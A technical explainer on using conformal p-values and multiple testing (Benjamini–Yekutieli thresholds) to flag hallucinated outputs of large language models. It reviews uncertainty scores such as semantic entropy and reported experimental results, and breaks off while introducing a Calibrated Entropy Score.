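# Using p-values from hypothesis tests to flag hallucinated outputs of large language models

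## Hallucinations, scores and p-values

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text reads fluently whether or not it is true, and researchers call fluent but false text a hallucination. Checking every output against a reference source is slow and often impossible. Many researchers instead compute a score from the model's probabilities, or from several of its answers to the same question, and treat a high score as a sign that the output may be hallucinated.

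A score alone does not determine the cut-off for flagging an output, since an entropy of 0.9 may be ordinary for one model and alarming for another. Hypothesis testing provides a way to set the cut-off. The tester collects outputs that have already been checked, ranks the new output's score among theirs, converts the rank into a p-value, and flags or accepts the output at an error rate chosen beforehand. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026) take this approach in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*. They start by presuming that the output is sound, whereas other methods start by presuming that it is wrong.

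### What counts as a hallucination

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, sort hallucinations by what they conflict with. A factual hallucination conflicts with verifiable facts. For example, a model asked about Thomas Edison's contributions replies that he developed the first practical telephone, which was Alexander Graham Bell's work. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with what the user supplied. In one of their examples, a retrieved passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the mountains. A summary can also be faithful but false if it accurately repeats an error in its source.

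Besides plain contradictions, the survey's categories include unverifiable inventions, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower drove a "Parisian tiger" to extinction. They also include ignored instructions and errors of internal logic, such as dividing 8 by 2 and getting 3.

Papers define hallucination differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats it as the opposite of faithfulness to a source and keeps truth about the world as a separate matter. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several overlapping schemes and concludes that the field is still working out its categories, although *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the split between factuality and faithfulness. The definition matters because every test described below needs examples that someone has labelled sound or hallucinated,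 and the test can only be as good as the definition the labellers used.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the narrower term "confabulation" for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data and repeats it every time is hallucinating but not confabulating. The distinction matters for the scores because asking the model again will not expose that kind of error.

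### Where the scores come from

The scores that take the least compute need only one answer and its token probabilities. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, use two unfinished sentences to show how these probabilities can signal a hallucination. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the distribution is flat, and whichever token the model generates is likely to be wrong.

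Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.3, the product is about 0.21. Because the product shrinks as answers get longer, researchers often average the negative logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which gives 0.40 here. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 1.49. Manakul and colleagues also take the maximum of the negative logarithms, here 1.20, which identifies the least probable token. This can be useful when a sentence is correct except for one invented date.

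Token entropy uses the alternatives as well as the token that the model chose. At one position it is

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. If two tokens share the probability evenly, H is 0.69 (with natural logarithms); if they split it 98 to 2, H is 0.10. A score for the whole sentence is then the average or the maximum over its positions.

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, class these scores as requiring little computation but "white-box", meaning that they need access to the model's internals or at least its probabilities. They also note, as a weakness, that token probabilities mix several kinds of uncertainty, and that some of these, such as uncertainty over how to word a fact, have nothing to do with whether the fact is right.

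Comparing repeated answers avoids both problems but requires running the model many times. Manakul and colleagues reason that if a model has knowledge of a subject, its answers will be similar each time, while invented facts will vary and contradict one another. This works only if the model answers with some randomness. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) note in *Generating with Confidence* that their sampling-based measures give degenerate results when the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness, is zero.

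Semantic entropy, the best known score of this kind, groups the sampled answers by meaning and takes the entropy over the groups. A second, usually smaller model checks whether two answers entail each other, and if they do, they go into the same group. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model gives the answers "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth" when asked which city Zeus was the patron god of. The first two answers have the same meaning, so the groups have shares of 2/3 and 1/3 and the semantic entropy is 0.64. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 1.10.

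These shares come from counting answers. *HalluScan* (2026) also counts answers, then divides the result by its largest possible value. The original version weights each group by the model's probabilities, so it needs access to them. Farquhar and colleagues found that the counting version performs about as well.

The grouping can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as 1998 in one answer and 1 October 1998 in the others. The grouping step treated the year and the full date as different meanings, so the entropy was high even though nothing was wrong with the answers.

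Lexical similarity compares the wording of sampled answers without assessing their meaning. It is the average ROUGE-L score over pairs of answers, where ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. High similarity suggests that a hallucination is less likely, so the suspicion score is the negative of this average.

Spectral scores instead treat similarity in meaning as a matter of degree. Lin and colleagues build a graph in which each answer is a point and each pair of answers has a link weighted by similarity. They then add up max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes the graph. If every pair of answers is either identical in meaning or unrelated, the sum equals the number of distinct meanings, which is 2 in the Zeus example. Graded similarities can give a fractional count. For example,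 two answers with a similarity of 0.5 count as one and a third meanings if each answer's similarity to itself is 1.

In their usual form, all three scores describe the question rather than any one answer to it. If nine samples say Olympia and one says Corinth, both answers have the same semantic entropy. Lin and colleagues call such a score "uncertainty" and reserve "confidence" for scores given to a particular answer. They found that confidence better predicts whether that answer is correct. Li and colleagues, who rely largely on repeated answers, likewise state their null hypothesis about the prompt, namely that it is not likely to produce a hallucination.

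### Tests, and why a low probability is not a p-value

A null hypothesis is a claim that stands until there is enough evidence against it. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For example, if the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair and 20 flips give 14 heads, the p-value is 0.058, the probability that a fair coin gives 14 or more heads. The tester chooses a significance level, alpha, before looking at the data, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below alpha. With alpha at 0.05, 14 heads are not enough to reject fairness, but 15 are, with a p-value of 0.021.

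A valid p-value is a number that, when the null hypothesis is true, falls at or below alpha with probability at most alpha, for any choice of alpha.

If the null hypothesis is that an output is sound, rejecting it means flagging the output. Flagging a sound output is a false alarm, and accepting a hallucinated one is a missed hallucination. Alpha caps only the rate of false alarms. The test's power is the chance that it flags a hallucinated output, and setting alpha does not guarantee high power. For example, a procedure that flags 5 per cent of outputs at random keeps false alarms to 5 per cent but catches only 5 per cent of hallucinations. (If the null hypothesis is instead that the answer is wrong, alpha caps the rate at which wrong answers are accepted.) A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the output has a 3 per cent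 chance of being sound.

A p-value adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one. The probability that a model assigns to its answer also lies between 0 and 1 and tends to be small when the model is unsure, but it covers only that exact answer. It can be tiny just because many answers are possible. Similarly, any particular sequence of 20 flips of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, so a probability that small is not evidence that the coin is crooked. Flagging every answer with a probability below 0.05 is therefore not equivalent to a hypothesis test at that level.

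A language model can word the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" in an example from Farquhar and colleagues, and it has to divide its probability among them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. "Computer" and "PC" compete for a fixed total probability even where they mean the same thing, so a correct answer can look improbable.

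Suppose a model is certain that the capital of France is Paris and spreads its probability evenly over 40 ways of saying so. Each wording then has a probability of 0.025. A tester who treats that probability as a p-value, with alpha set at 0.05, will flag every wording as a hallucination, so the false-alarm rate on this question is 100 per cent instead of the intended 5 per cent.

Length also distorts an answer's probability. If every token has probability 0.9, a 20-token answer has probability 0.12 and a 60-token answer has probability 0.002, even though the model's confidence per token is the same. Perplexity corrects for length (it is 1.11 for both answers), but it is not a p-value. Calculating a p-value requires knowing how non-hallucinated answers usually score.

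### The conformal p-value

For the coin, arithmetic supplies the distribution of results under the null hypothesis. Nobody has such a formula for the semantic entropy of a model's sound answers. The conformal p-value, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others from the late 1990s, replaces the formula with a sample. The tester gathers a calibration set of n examples for which the null hypothesis is known to hold; where the null hypothesis is soundness, these are n sound outputs. The tester computes the score of each, computes the score of the new output, and sets

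p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1).

Writers on conformal methods call the score a non-conformity score because it measures how much a new case differs from the calibration examples. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies conformal p-values for detecting outliers in general. In that paper a low score, rather than a high one, suggests an outlier, so the p-value is based on the number of calibration scores at or below the new one.

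The formula is valid under an assumption called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if reordering it in any way leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, though they are not independent, because each card dealt changes what is left. For the test, the assumption means that if the new output is sound, only its label as "new" distinguishes it from the calibration outputs.

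The proof ranks the new score together with the n calibration scores. The p-value p is the fraction of these n + 1 scores that are at least as large as the new one, and the 1 in the numerator counts the new score itself. If there are no ties, p is the new score's rank from the top divided by n + 1, so p is at most alpha exactly when the new score is among the k largest, where k is alpha × (n + 1) rounded down. Under exchangeability the new score is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks, so this happens with probability k/(n + 1), which is at most alpha. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) gives the argument in a few lines and calls the result well known.

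A score is extreme if at most k of the n + 1 scores, including itself, are at least as large as it. Even with ties, at most k scores can be extreme, because every extreme score is at least as large as the smallest extreme score, and at most k scores are that large. Exchangeability makes each of the n + 1 scores equally likely to be extreme, so the probability that the new output's score is extreme is at most k/(n + 1).

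This example calculation uses 19 invented calibration scores, sorted in increasing order: 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.19, 0.22, 0.24, 0.27, 0.31, 0.34, 0.38, 0.43, 0.47, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71, 0.88 and 1.20. They might be the average negative log-probabilities of 19 answers that a person has confirmed.

| New score | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 | 11/20 = 0.55 |
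| 0.65 | 3 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 1.50 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 9.00 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |

With alpha at 0.10, the test flags any output that scores above 0.88. In practice, using the p-value just means applying a cut-off to the score, chosen to control the false-alarm rate.

The last two rows show how a small calibration set limits the test. A score of 9.00 is far more extreme than 1.50, but both have a p-value of 1/20, the smallest possible with 19 calibration scores. A test with alpha set at 0.04 would therefore never flag anything. Testing at 0.01 requires at least 99 calibration examples.

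Dropping the 1 from the numerator and denominator to remove this lower limit would break the guarantee. A sound output has a one in 20 chance of scoring higher than all 19 calibration outputs. Its p-value would then be 0, so the test would flag it at every significance level.

Ties can raise the smallest possible p-value further. Semantic entropy computed by counting reaches its maximum when every sampled answer has a different meaning. If two of the 19 calibration questions have that maximum score, no new question can get a p-value below 3/20.

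The proof does not require a good score and holds even if the score is a random number. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that conformal guarantees hold for any score function, but also that choosing the score is the most important decision in practice. In a hallucination test, a bad score reduces power without changing the false-alarm rate.

The proof requires the tester to choose the score without using the calibration data. A tester who tries five scores on the calibration set and keeps the one that looks best there treats the calibration outputs differently from the new output, so exchangeability no longer holds.

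### One calibration set, or the average over many

The probability in the proof is taken over the random draws of both the new output and the calibration set. The guarantee therefore applies to the average false alarm rate across many testers, each with a fresh calibration set, which is at most alpha. But a company that builds a hallucination detector labels one calibration set and uses it for every output from then on. If the 19 scores above happen to be low, the cut-off is too low, and the detector will raise too many false alarms for as long as it runs. Bates and colleagues criticize the average guarantee for this reason.

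The actual false-alarm rate varies from one calibration set to the next. The cut-off is the k-th largest calibration score, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all sound outputs that would score above it. If the calibration outputs are independent draws and the scores have no ties, this rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whatever the model or the score. Its standard deviation is close to the square root of alpha(1 − alpha)/(n + 2).

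For n = 1,000 and alpha = 0.1, k is 100. The false-alarm rate then averages just under 10 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, so most calibration sets give a rate between 8 and 12 per cent, which few people would mind. With n = 19, the standard deviation is 6.5 points, and about one calibration set in twelve gives a false-alarm rate above 20 per cent, twice the target.

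A smaller alpha requires more calibration data, because the spread of the actual rate relative to alpha shrinks only with the square root of n × alpha. Bates and colleagues note that with alpha at 0.01, the actual rate can quite possibly exceed 0.015 even with 1,600 calibration points.

A stronger guarantee applies to the particular calibration set being used. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) formalizes it with an error rate and a second parameter, delta, which is the accepted chance of drawing a calibration set for which that error rate fails to hold. Meeting this guarantee requires testing slightly more strictly than alpha, which sacrifices some power. With 1,000 calibration scores, a tester who wants to be 90 per cent sure of a false-alarm rate no higher than 10 per cent should flag an output only if it ranks among the top 88 of the 1,001 scores, whereas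 the average guarantee would allow the top 100.

Bates and colleagues set an even stricter requirement, that p-values be valid at every significance level simultaneously for at least 90 per cent of calibration sets. This matters when a procedure compares p-values with several thresholds at once, but it makes the p-values larger. With 1,000 calibration points, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of about 0.025 to 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

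The stronger guarantee needs a stronger assumption. Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues show their results for a given calibration set under independence, and they explain that exchangeability alone is not enough for these results. Suppose a pool contains exactly 20 sound answers, of which 19 are drawn at random for calibration and the remaining one is tested. The 20 scores are exchangeable, so the average guarantee holds, and with alpha at 0.05 and no ties the test raises a false alarm in one draw out of 20. But the 19 calibration answers determine which answer is tested, so the false-alarm rate for any given calibration set is either 0 or 100 per cent.

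## Presuming the output sound and combining several scores

The main reason to presume an output sound is that alpha then caps the rate of false alarms. This matters because, after every flag, either a reviewer has to check the answer or the system withholds it from a user who may have needed it.

The calibration set also needs only sound examples. The next model may produce kinds of hallucination that nobody has labelled yet, and a classifier trained on known kinds can miss them. A test calibrated on sound outputs assumes nothing about what hallucinations look like. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2023) designed a test for a similar problem in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing*. It detects inputs unlike the model's training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier trained only on animals and vehicles. The test uses no examples of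 such inputs because nobody can predict which ones will arrive.

The drawback is that nobody can guarantee the test's power without knowing something about the hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues also point out that a large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, so accepting an output means only that the test did not find it unusual.

Calibrating only on sound outputs also saves less labelling than it seems to, because someone still has to check outputs to find the sound ones. In the main experiments by Li and colleagues, who adapted the out-of-distribution test to language models, 63 to 79 per cent of the prompts counted as hallucinated and were therefore not used for calibration.

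### A hypothesis about the prompt

Li and colleagues test whether a prompt is likely to produce hallucinations. To label each prompt, they sample 20 answers and compare each one with a reference answer. They label the prompt sound if at least 18 answers pass (16 on one dataset).

The label applies to the prompt, so it may not fit the answer that a user sees. If a model answers a question correctly 17 times out of 20, the prompt counts as hallucinated and flagging it counts as a success, even though a user who receives one of those answers has an 85 per cent chance of getting a correct one. With 18 correct answers, the prompt counts as sound and flagging it counts as a false alarm, but the user still has a 10 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer. Labelling prompts this way suits a developer who wants to know which questions a model handles unreliably better than it suits a reader deciding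 whether to believe one answer.

### Why not just add up the scores?

The method combines seven scores, all computed from the 20 sampled answers. Four are the weighted and counting versions of semantic entropy and of alpha semantic entropy, which groups the answers with a different algorithm. The other three are lexical similarity, the spectral score, and kernel semantic entropy, which uses graded similarities between answers instead of sorting them into groups.

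Adding the scores would be simpler, but they have different scales, and a sum can hide evidence. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, gives an example with two independent scores that follow a standard normal distribution when the input is ordinary. If an unusual input raises the first score by 1 on average and lowers the second by 1, the sum has exactly the same distribution as before. A test of the sum with alpha at 0.10 then detects 10 per cent of these inputs, no better than flagging at random. Testing the two scores separately, with thresholds that keep the overall false-alarm rate at 10 per cent, detects about 26 per cent.

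The sum does better than separate tests when both scores move in the same direction. If both rise by 1, the sum detects about 55 per cent of hallucinations and the separate tests about 47 per cent. A tester who knows how hallucinations affect the scores can use that knowledge to choose between the two methods, but separate testing is the safer choice without it.

Combining several scores made detection more reliable for images. Magesh and colleagues took a network trained on a standard set of small photographs and tested how well different methods detected images from four other sources, at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. One popular score detected 97 per cent of the images from one source but only 42 per cent of those from another. A test combining nine scores detected between 95 and 98 per cent for all four sources. A simple vote, which flagged an image if at least half the scores exceeded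 their cut-offs, detected only 81 to 84 per cent.

### From several p-values to one decision

The algorithm starts with K scores, all arranged so that higher means more suspect. Each score has its own null hypothesis, namely that its value comes from the distribution that the score has over sound prompts. For a new prompt, the tester

1. computes the K scores;
2. turns each into a conformal p-value by ranking it among the values of the same score on the calibration prompts;
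3. sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest;
4. compares the j-th smallest with the j-th threshold, for every j from 1 to K;
5. flags the prompt if any p-value is at or below its threshold.

The j-th threshold is

(j / K) × α / [(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)].

The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K accounts for possible dependence between the scores. The tester chooses ε as a safety margin against an unlucky calibration set.

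In an invented example with three scores, 999 calibration prompts, alpha at 0.10 and ε at 1, the sum is 1.83. The first threshold is therefore 0.1 / (3 × 2 × 1.83) = 0.0091, and the second and third are two and three times as large.

| Rank of p-value | Threshold | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.0091 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Second | 0.0182 | 0.022 | 0.210 |
| Largest | 0.0273 | 0.025 | 0.430 |

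The test flags prompt A because its largest p-value, 0.025, is below the third threshold. None of its scores is extreme enough to meet the first threshold, but all three are fairly extreme. Prompt B has the smallest p-value in the table, but the test accepts it because its other two scores look ordinary.

The simpler Bonferroni method would reverse both decisions. It compares every p-value with the same threshold of 0.0167, which is alpha divided by K (and here by 1 + ε as well). Only prompt B has a p-value below that. Which method has more power depends on whether hallucinations tend to disturb one score a lot or several scores moderately. In the image experiments, Magesh and colleagues found that the Bonferroni method generally detected less. With the network above, it caught 91 per cent of house-number images, compared with 95 per cent for the sorted thresholds.

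### Why the thresholds allow for dependence

The thresholds come from *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001). The paper's procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among rejected hypotheses. If a prompt is sound, all K null hypotheses are true, so any rejection is a mistake. The false discovery rate is then the probability of at least one rejection, which is the false-alarm rate.

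The sum arises as follows. If we ignore ε and call the first threshold t, the j-th threshold is j × t. Suppose the test flags a sound prompt, and let m be the highest rank at which a p-value meets its threshold. Exactly m p-values are then at or below m × t. We assign each of them an equal share, 1/m, of the false alarm.

A p-value between (j − 1) × t and j × t can get blame only if m is at least j, so its share is at most 1/j. When the prompt is sound, an exact p-value falls in that band with probability t. The expected blame for one score is therefore at most t × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). Multiplying by K gives a limit on the false-alarm rate, which equals alpha by the definition of t. This limit holds however the scores are related to one another.

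Without the correction, the thresholds would be j × α / K. Benjamini and Yekutieli cite an earlier result that the false-alarm rate can then reach α times the sum. For seven scores the sum is 2.59, so a nominal 10 per cent could become 26 per cent. They describe the joint distribution that produces this worst case as "quite bizarre" and rare in practice, yet guarding against it gives up some power on every prompt.

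They also prove that the uncorrected thresholds, which are 2.59 times as large with seven scores, are valid under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher value of any score whose null hypothesis is true must never make high values of the other scores less likely. Magesh and colleagues argue that this condition fails for several scores computed from one input, so they keep the correction. Hallucination scores may well rise and fall together, but without a proof that they meet the condition, the uncorrected thresholds are not guaranteed to be valid.

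Fisher's method, a classic way to pool p-values, can raise too many false alarms when the scores are dependent. It adds up the logarithms of the p-values, multiplies the sum by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. The method is very good at detecting many moderately small p-values, but it requires them to be independent, and seven scores computed from the same 20 answers are not. In the extreme case where all seven are the same score under different names, Fisher's method with alpha at 0.10 flags every prompt whose p-value is at or below 0.22, so the false-alarm rate is 22 per cent. The Benjamini–Yekutieli thresholds give a rate of 3.9 per cent in the same situation, which is safe but stricter than necessary.

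Bates and colleagues found that Fisher's method can also fail with a single score. They use it to pool the p-values of a batch of new cases and test whether the batch contains any outliers. Those p-values depend on one another because they all use the same calibration set. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a test at the 5 per cent level wrongly detects outliers 20.5 per cent of the time.

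### How many calibration prompts the guarantee needs

If the calibration set is large enough, the method offers the stronger of the two guarantees described earlier: with probability at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate for that set is at most alpha.

With n calibration prompts, let a_j be (n + 1) times the j-th threshold, rounded down. A p-value meets the j-th threshold if the new score is among the a_j highest of the n + 1 scores. The rate at which sound prompts meet this threshold follows the same Beta distribution as before, with a_j in place of k and a mean of a_j / (n + 1). The condition is that, for every j, this rate exceeds 1 + ε times its mean with probability at most δ / K². Dividing by K² accounts for all K² pairs of score and threshold. If every rate stays within 1 + ε times its mean, the factor 1 + ε in the thresholds compensates for any rates above their means.

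Li and colleagues note that the required size depends only on alpha, ε, δ and K, so anyone can check it without knowing the model or the dataset. In the three-score example, a_1 is 9. The rate exceeds twice its mean with probability 0.0068. Multiplying by 9 gives 0.061, so the 999 prompts are enough for about 94 per cent confidence.

Combining seven scores requires much more calibration data. With the experiments' 1,000 calibration prompts, alpha at 0.10 and ε at 1, the first threshold is 0.00275 and a_1 is only 2. The rate at which sound prompts land in the top two averages 0.2 per cent across calibration sets, but exceeds 0.4 per cent in about 9 per cent of them. The condition would therefore require δ to be at least 49 × 0.091, or about 4.5, which is impossible because δ is a probability.

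A larger ε makes the condition easier to meet but reduces the test's power. No δ below 1 works until ε reaches about 2.9. At ε = 4.5, the condition holds with δ = 0.2, which is 80 per cent confidence. But then a single score can flag a prompt only if it is higher than all 1,000 calibration scores, two scores can do so only if both are in the top two, and so on. The false-alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets, is at most 1.8 per cent, far below the permitted 10 per cent. Raising ε any further puts the first threshold below 1/1,001, the smallest possible p-value, so a single score could never flag a prompt on its own.

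With ε kept at 1, 90 per cent confidence requires 4,718 sound prompts. No dataset in the study contains that many for any model. The largest number in the main experiments is about 3,070, for one model on trivia questions.

The theorem gives no guarantee for seven scores and 1,000 prompts unless ε is large. The false-alarm rate may still be low enough when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and the proof is deliberately cautious. In an August 2025 preprint that used four scores, Li and colleagues concede that 1,000 prompts are too few for the theoretical guarantee. In the published version, they say that small datasets make it hard to collect enough prompts, and argue that strong results in practice do not require so many.

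### Results on question answering

The main experiments used four open models with up to about 16 billion parameters: Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-v2-Lite. The questions came from HaluEval (10,000 questions from a hallucination benchmark), TriviaQA (9,960 trivia questions) and CoQA (7,983 questions from conversations about a passage).

Li and colleagues counted an answer as sound if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer was above 0.3, a rule that mislabels some answers. They drew 1,000 sound prompts at random for calibration and repeated each experiment ten times with new draws. Sampling the answers and computing the scores took about three days per experiment, while combining the p-values took less than a tenth of a second.

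They report two measures. AUROC is the chance that a random hallucinated prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random sound one, so 50 per cent is guessing. The other measure is power at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The results for Mistral-7B, in per cent, show the pattern:

| Dataset | Combined: AUROC | Combined: power | Best single score: AUROC | Best single score: power | Lexical similarity: AUROC | Lexical similarity: power |
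|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 88.7 | 71.7 | 88.9 | 69.9 | 85.6 | 45.7 |
| CoQA | 91.2 | 75.8 | 90.3 | 73.6 | 89.3 | 68.3 |
| TriviaQA | 94.8 | 87.1 | 94.6 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 0.0 |

The combination had the highest power on all 12 pairs of model and dataset in the main experiments, and the highest AUROC on ten. Its lead in power over the best single score for each pair ranged from almost nothing to 5.6 percentage points. This is a demanding comparison, because the best single score changes from pair to pair and a tester would not know beforehand which to use. Over the full set of experiments, which included other models and another way of labelling, the combination averaged an AUROC of 89.4 per cent. The spectral score had the highest average of any single score, at 87.5 per cent. Majority voting and averaging, two simpler ways of combining scores, both averaged 87.2 per cent.

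Combining gains a modest 1.9 points over the spectral score. The stronger argument for combining is that it protects against a score that fails badly, as lexical similarity did on TriviaQA. For Mistral-7B, lexical similarity ranked 86 per cent of pairs correctly but flagged no hallucinated prompts at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate. This can happen if about a tenth of the sound prompts score at least as high as the most suspicious hallucinated one, because any cut-off low enough to catch a hallucination then flags too many sound prompts. For Llama-2-13B, the power of lexical similarity averaged 30 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points over the ten repetitions.

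Magesh and colleagues warned about relying on AUROC because one test can have a higher AUROC than another and still detect fewer hallucinations at every false-alarm rate low enough to be useful.

Combining scores works less well when most of them are poor. Li and colleagues also tested two small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Sampled solutions to a problem often differ in their steps and wording, which makes the scores based on meaning less reliable, and several did no better than guessing. Lexical similarity, which had failed on TriviaQA, was the best score on GSM8K. With Llama-3.2-3B, it had a power of 64 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the combination.

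The results were similar for Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model that writes long answers. On CoQA, semantic entropy by counting had an AUROC of 34 per cent, so it tended to rank sound prompts as more suspicious than hallucinated ones. The combination reached 76 per cent, below the spectral score's 82 per cent.

The thresholds explain much of this. With one score and alpha at 0.10, a prompt needs a p-value of 0.10 or less to be flagged. If six useless scores are added, the good score's p-value may have to be 0.0055 or less to flag the prompt by itself, even with ε at zero. Loosening all the thresholds together does not solve the problem, because the useless scores then raise false alarms and use up part of the 10 per cent of false alarms allowed. A tester who knows that some scores fail on a task should leave them out.

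Increasing the calibration data from 1,000 to 2,000 prompts raised the AUROC by at most 0.2 points, and mixing calibration prompts from CoQA and TriviaQA had a similarly small effect.

### What a fixed 10 per cent leaves untested

Comparing the power of several detectors is fair only if they all have the same false-alarm rate, so Li and colleagues fix that rate at 10 per cent. According to the preprint, they chose the multiplier in the thresholds "empirically" to meet this requirement, instead of calculating it from alpha, ε and K. For the single scores, they likewise chose the cut-off that gave the required rate on sound prompts.

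In such a comparison, the experimenters set the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent, which they could do with any score, with or without p-values. The comparison therefore cannot test the method's guarantee that a tester who sets alpha to 0.10 in advance will get a false-alarm rate of at most 10 per cent on new prompts.

A direct check would be to fix alpha and ε first, calculate the thresholds, and then count the flags on sound prompts not used in calibration. Magesh and colleagues did this for images, using 5,000 calibration examples. The measured false-alarm rate stayed within the theoretical limit in all four combinations of network and dataset, though it was close to the limit in one and well below it in another.

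The power figures for language models were also obtained with the tuned thresholds. Thresholds calculated from the formula with ε = 1 would keep the average false-alarm rate at or below 5 per cent. With ε = 4.5, the smallest value at which 1,000 prompts give 80 per cent confidence, the limit would be 1.8 per cent. At those rates the test would catch fewer hallucinations than the published results suggest.

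## Testing the token probabilities of a single answer

The combined test requires a lot of computation because all seven of its scores come from 20 sampled answers. A model already computes token probabilities as it writes an answer, so a test that needs only those probabilities adds almost no computation. Such a test also evaluates the answer that the user sees, rather than the prompt as the combined test does.

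*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation* (Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues, 2024) trained simple classifiers on four numbers per text, including the lowest and the average token probability. On a benchmark where half the summaries were hallucinated, the best classifiers were right 98 per cent of the time. But they did just as well without the source documents, so they had probably learned how the benchmark's hallucinated summaries are worded. Such classifiers also need labelled hallucinations for training, and they put no limit on the false alarm rate.

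Commercial services often reveal only the most probable tokens at each position. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trained detector works well on a single answer with only the top ten tokens.

### Can one answer replace ten?

Gabriel and Wang (2026) argue in *The First Token Knows* that, for short factual questions, repeated sampling uses extra compute to measure uncertainty that is already visible in the first token. For example, a model's uncertainty about who wrote a play shows up in its probabilities for the first token of the name, because that token limits which names can follow. They take the 100 most probable tokens at the first position with real content, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the entropy. Dividing by log 100 gives a score between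 0 and 1.

Gabriel and Wang compared this score with how closely ten sampled answers agreed in meaning, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. The first-token score had an average AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for agreement, and used about one eleventh of the computation to generate answers. It was better by a statistically significant margin in three of the six model-dataset pairs, so they describe the two methods as matching.

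Combining the two scores raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that they mostly carry the same information. But the gain reached 0.045 for one model on trivia questions, and *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) argues that the two kinds of uncertainty fail in different cases, so it pools token probabilities over several sampled answers. Gabriel and Wang limit their claim to short answers given without reference documents. Neither approach reliably catches a model's confident errors.

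### The Calibrated Entropy Score

None of these methods tests a hypothesis. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) set up such a test for single answers in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. They first collect answers that a person or another model has judged sound. They then pool the token entropies from these answers and compute F0(x), the share of pooled tokens with an entropy of x or less.

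The null hypothesis is that the entropies of a new answer are consistent with F0. This is a proxy for the answer being sound, so the test can flag a true answer with unusual wording or miss a false answer that the model gives confidently.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a standard way to test this null hypothesis. Its statistic, the KS distance, is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions, here F0 and the corresponding curve for the new answer. If the tokens are independent, the test gives a valid p-value. But it has little power when an answer has only a few tokens, and it can also reject the null hypothesis because entropies are unusually low, which is no reason to suspect a hallucination.

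Villani and colleagues therefore replace the KS distance with the Calibrated Entropy Score:

CES = √[F0(average entropy) × F0(maximum entropy)].

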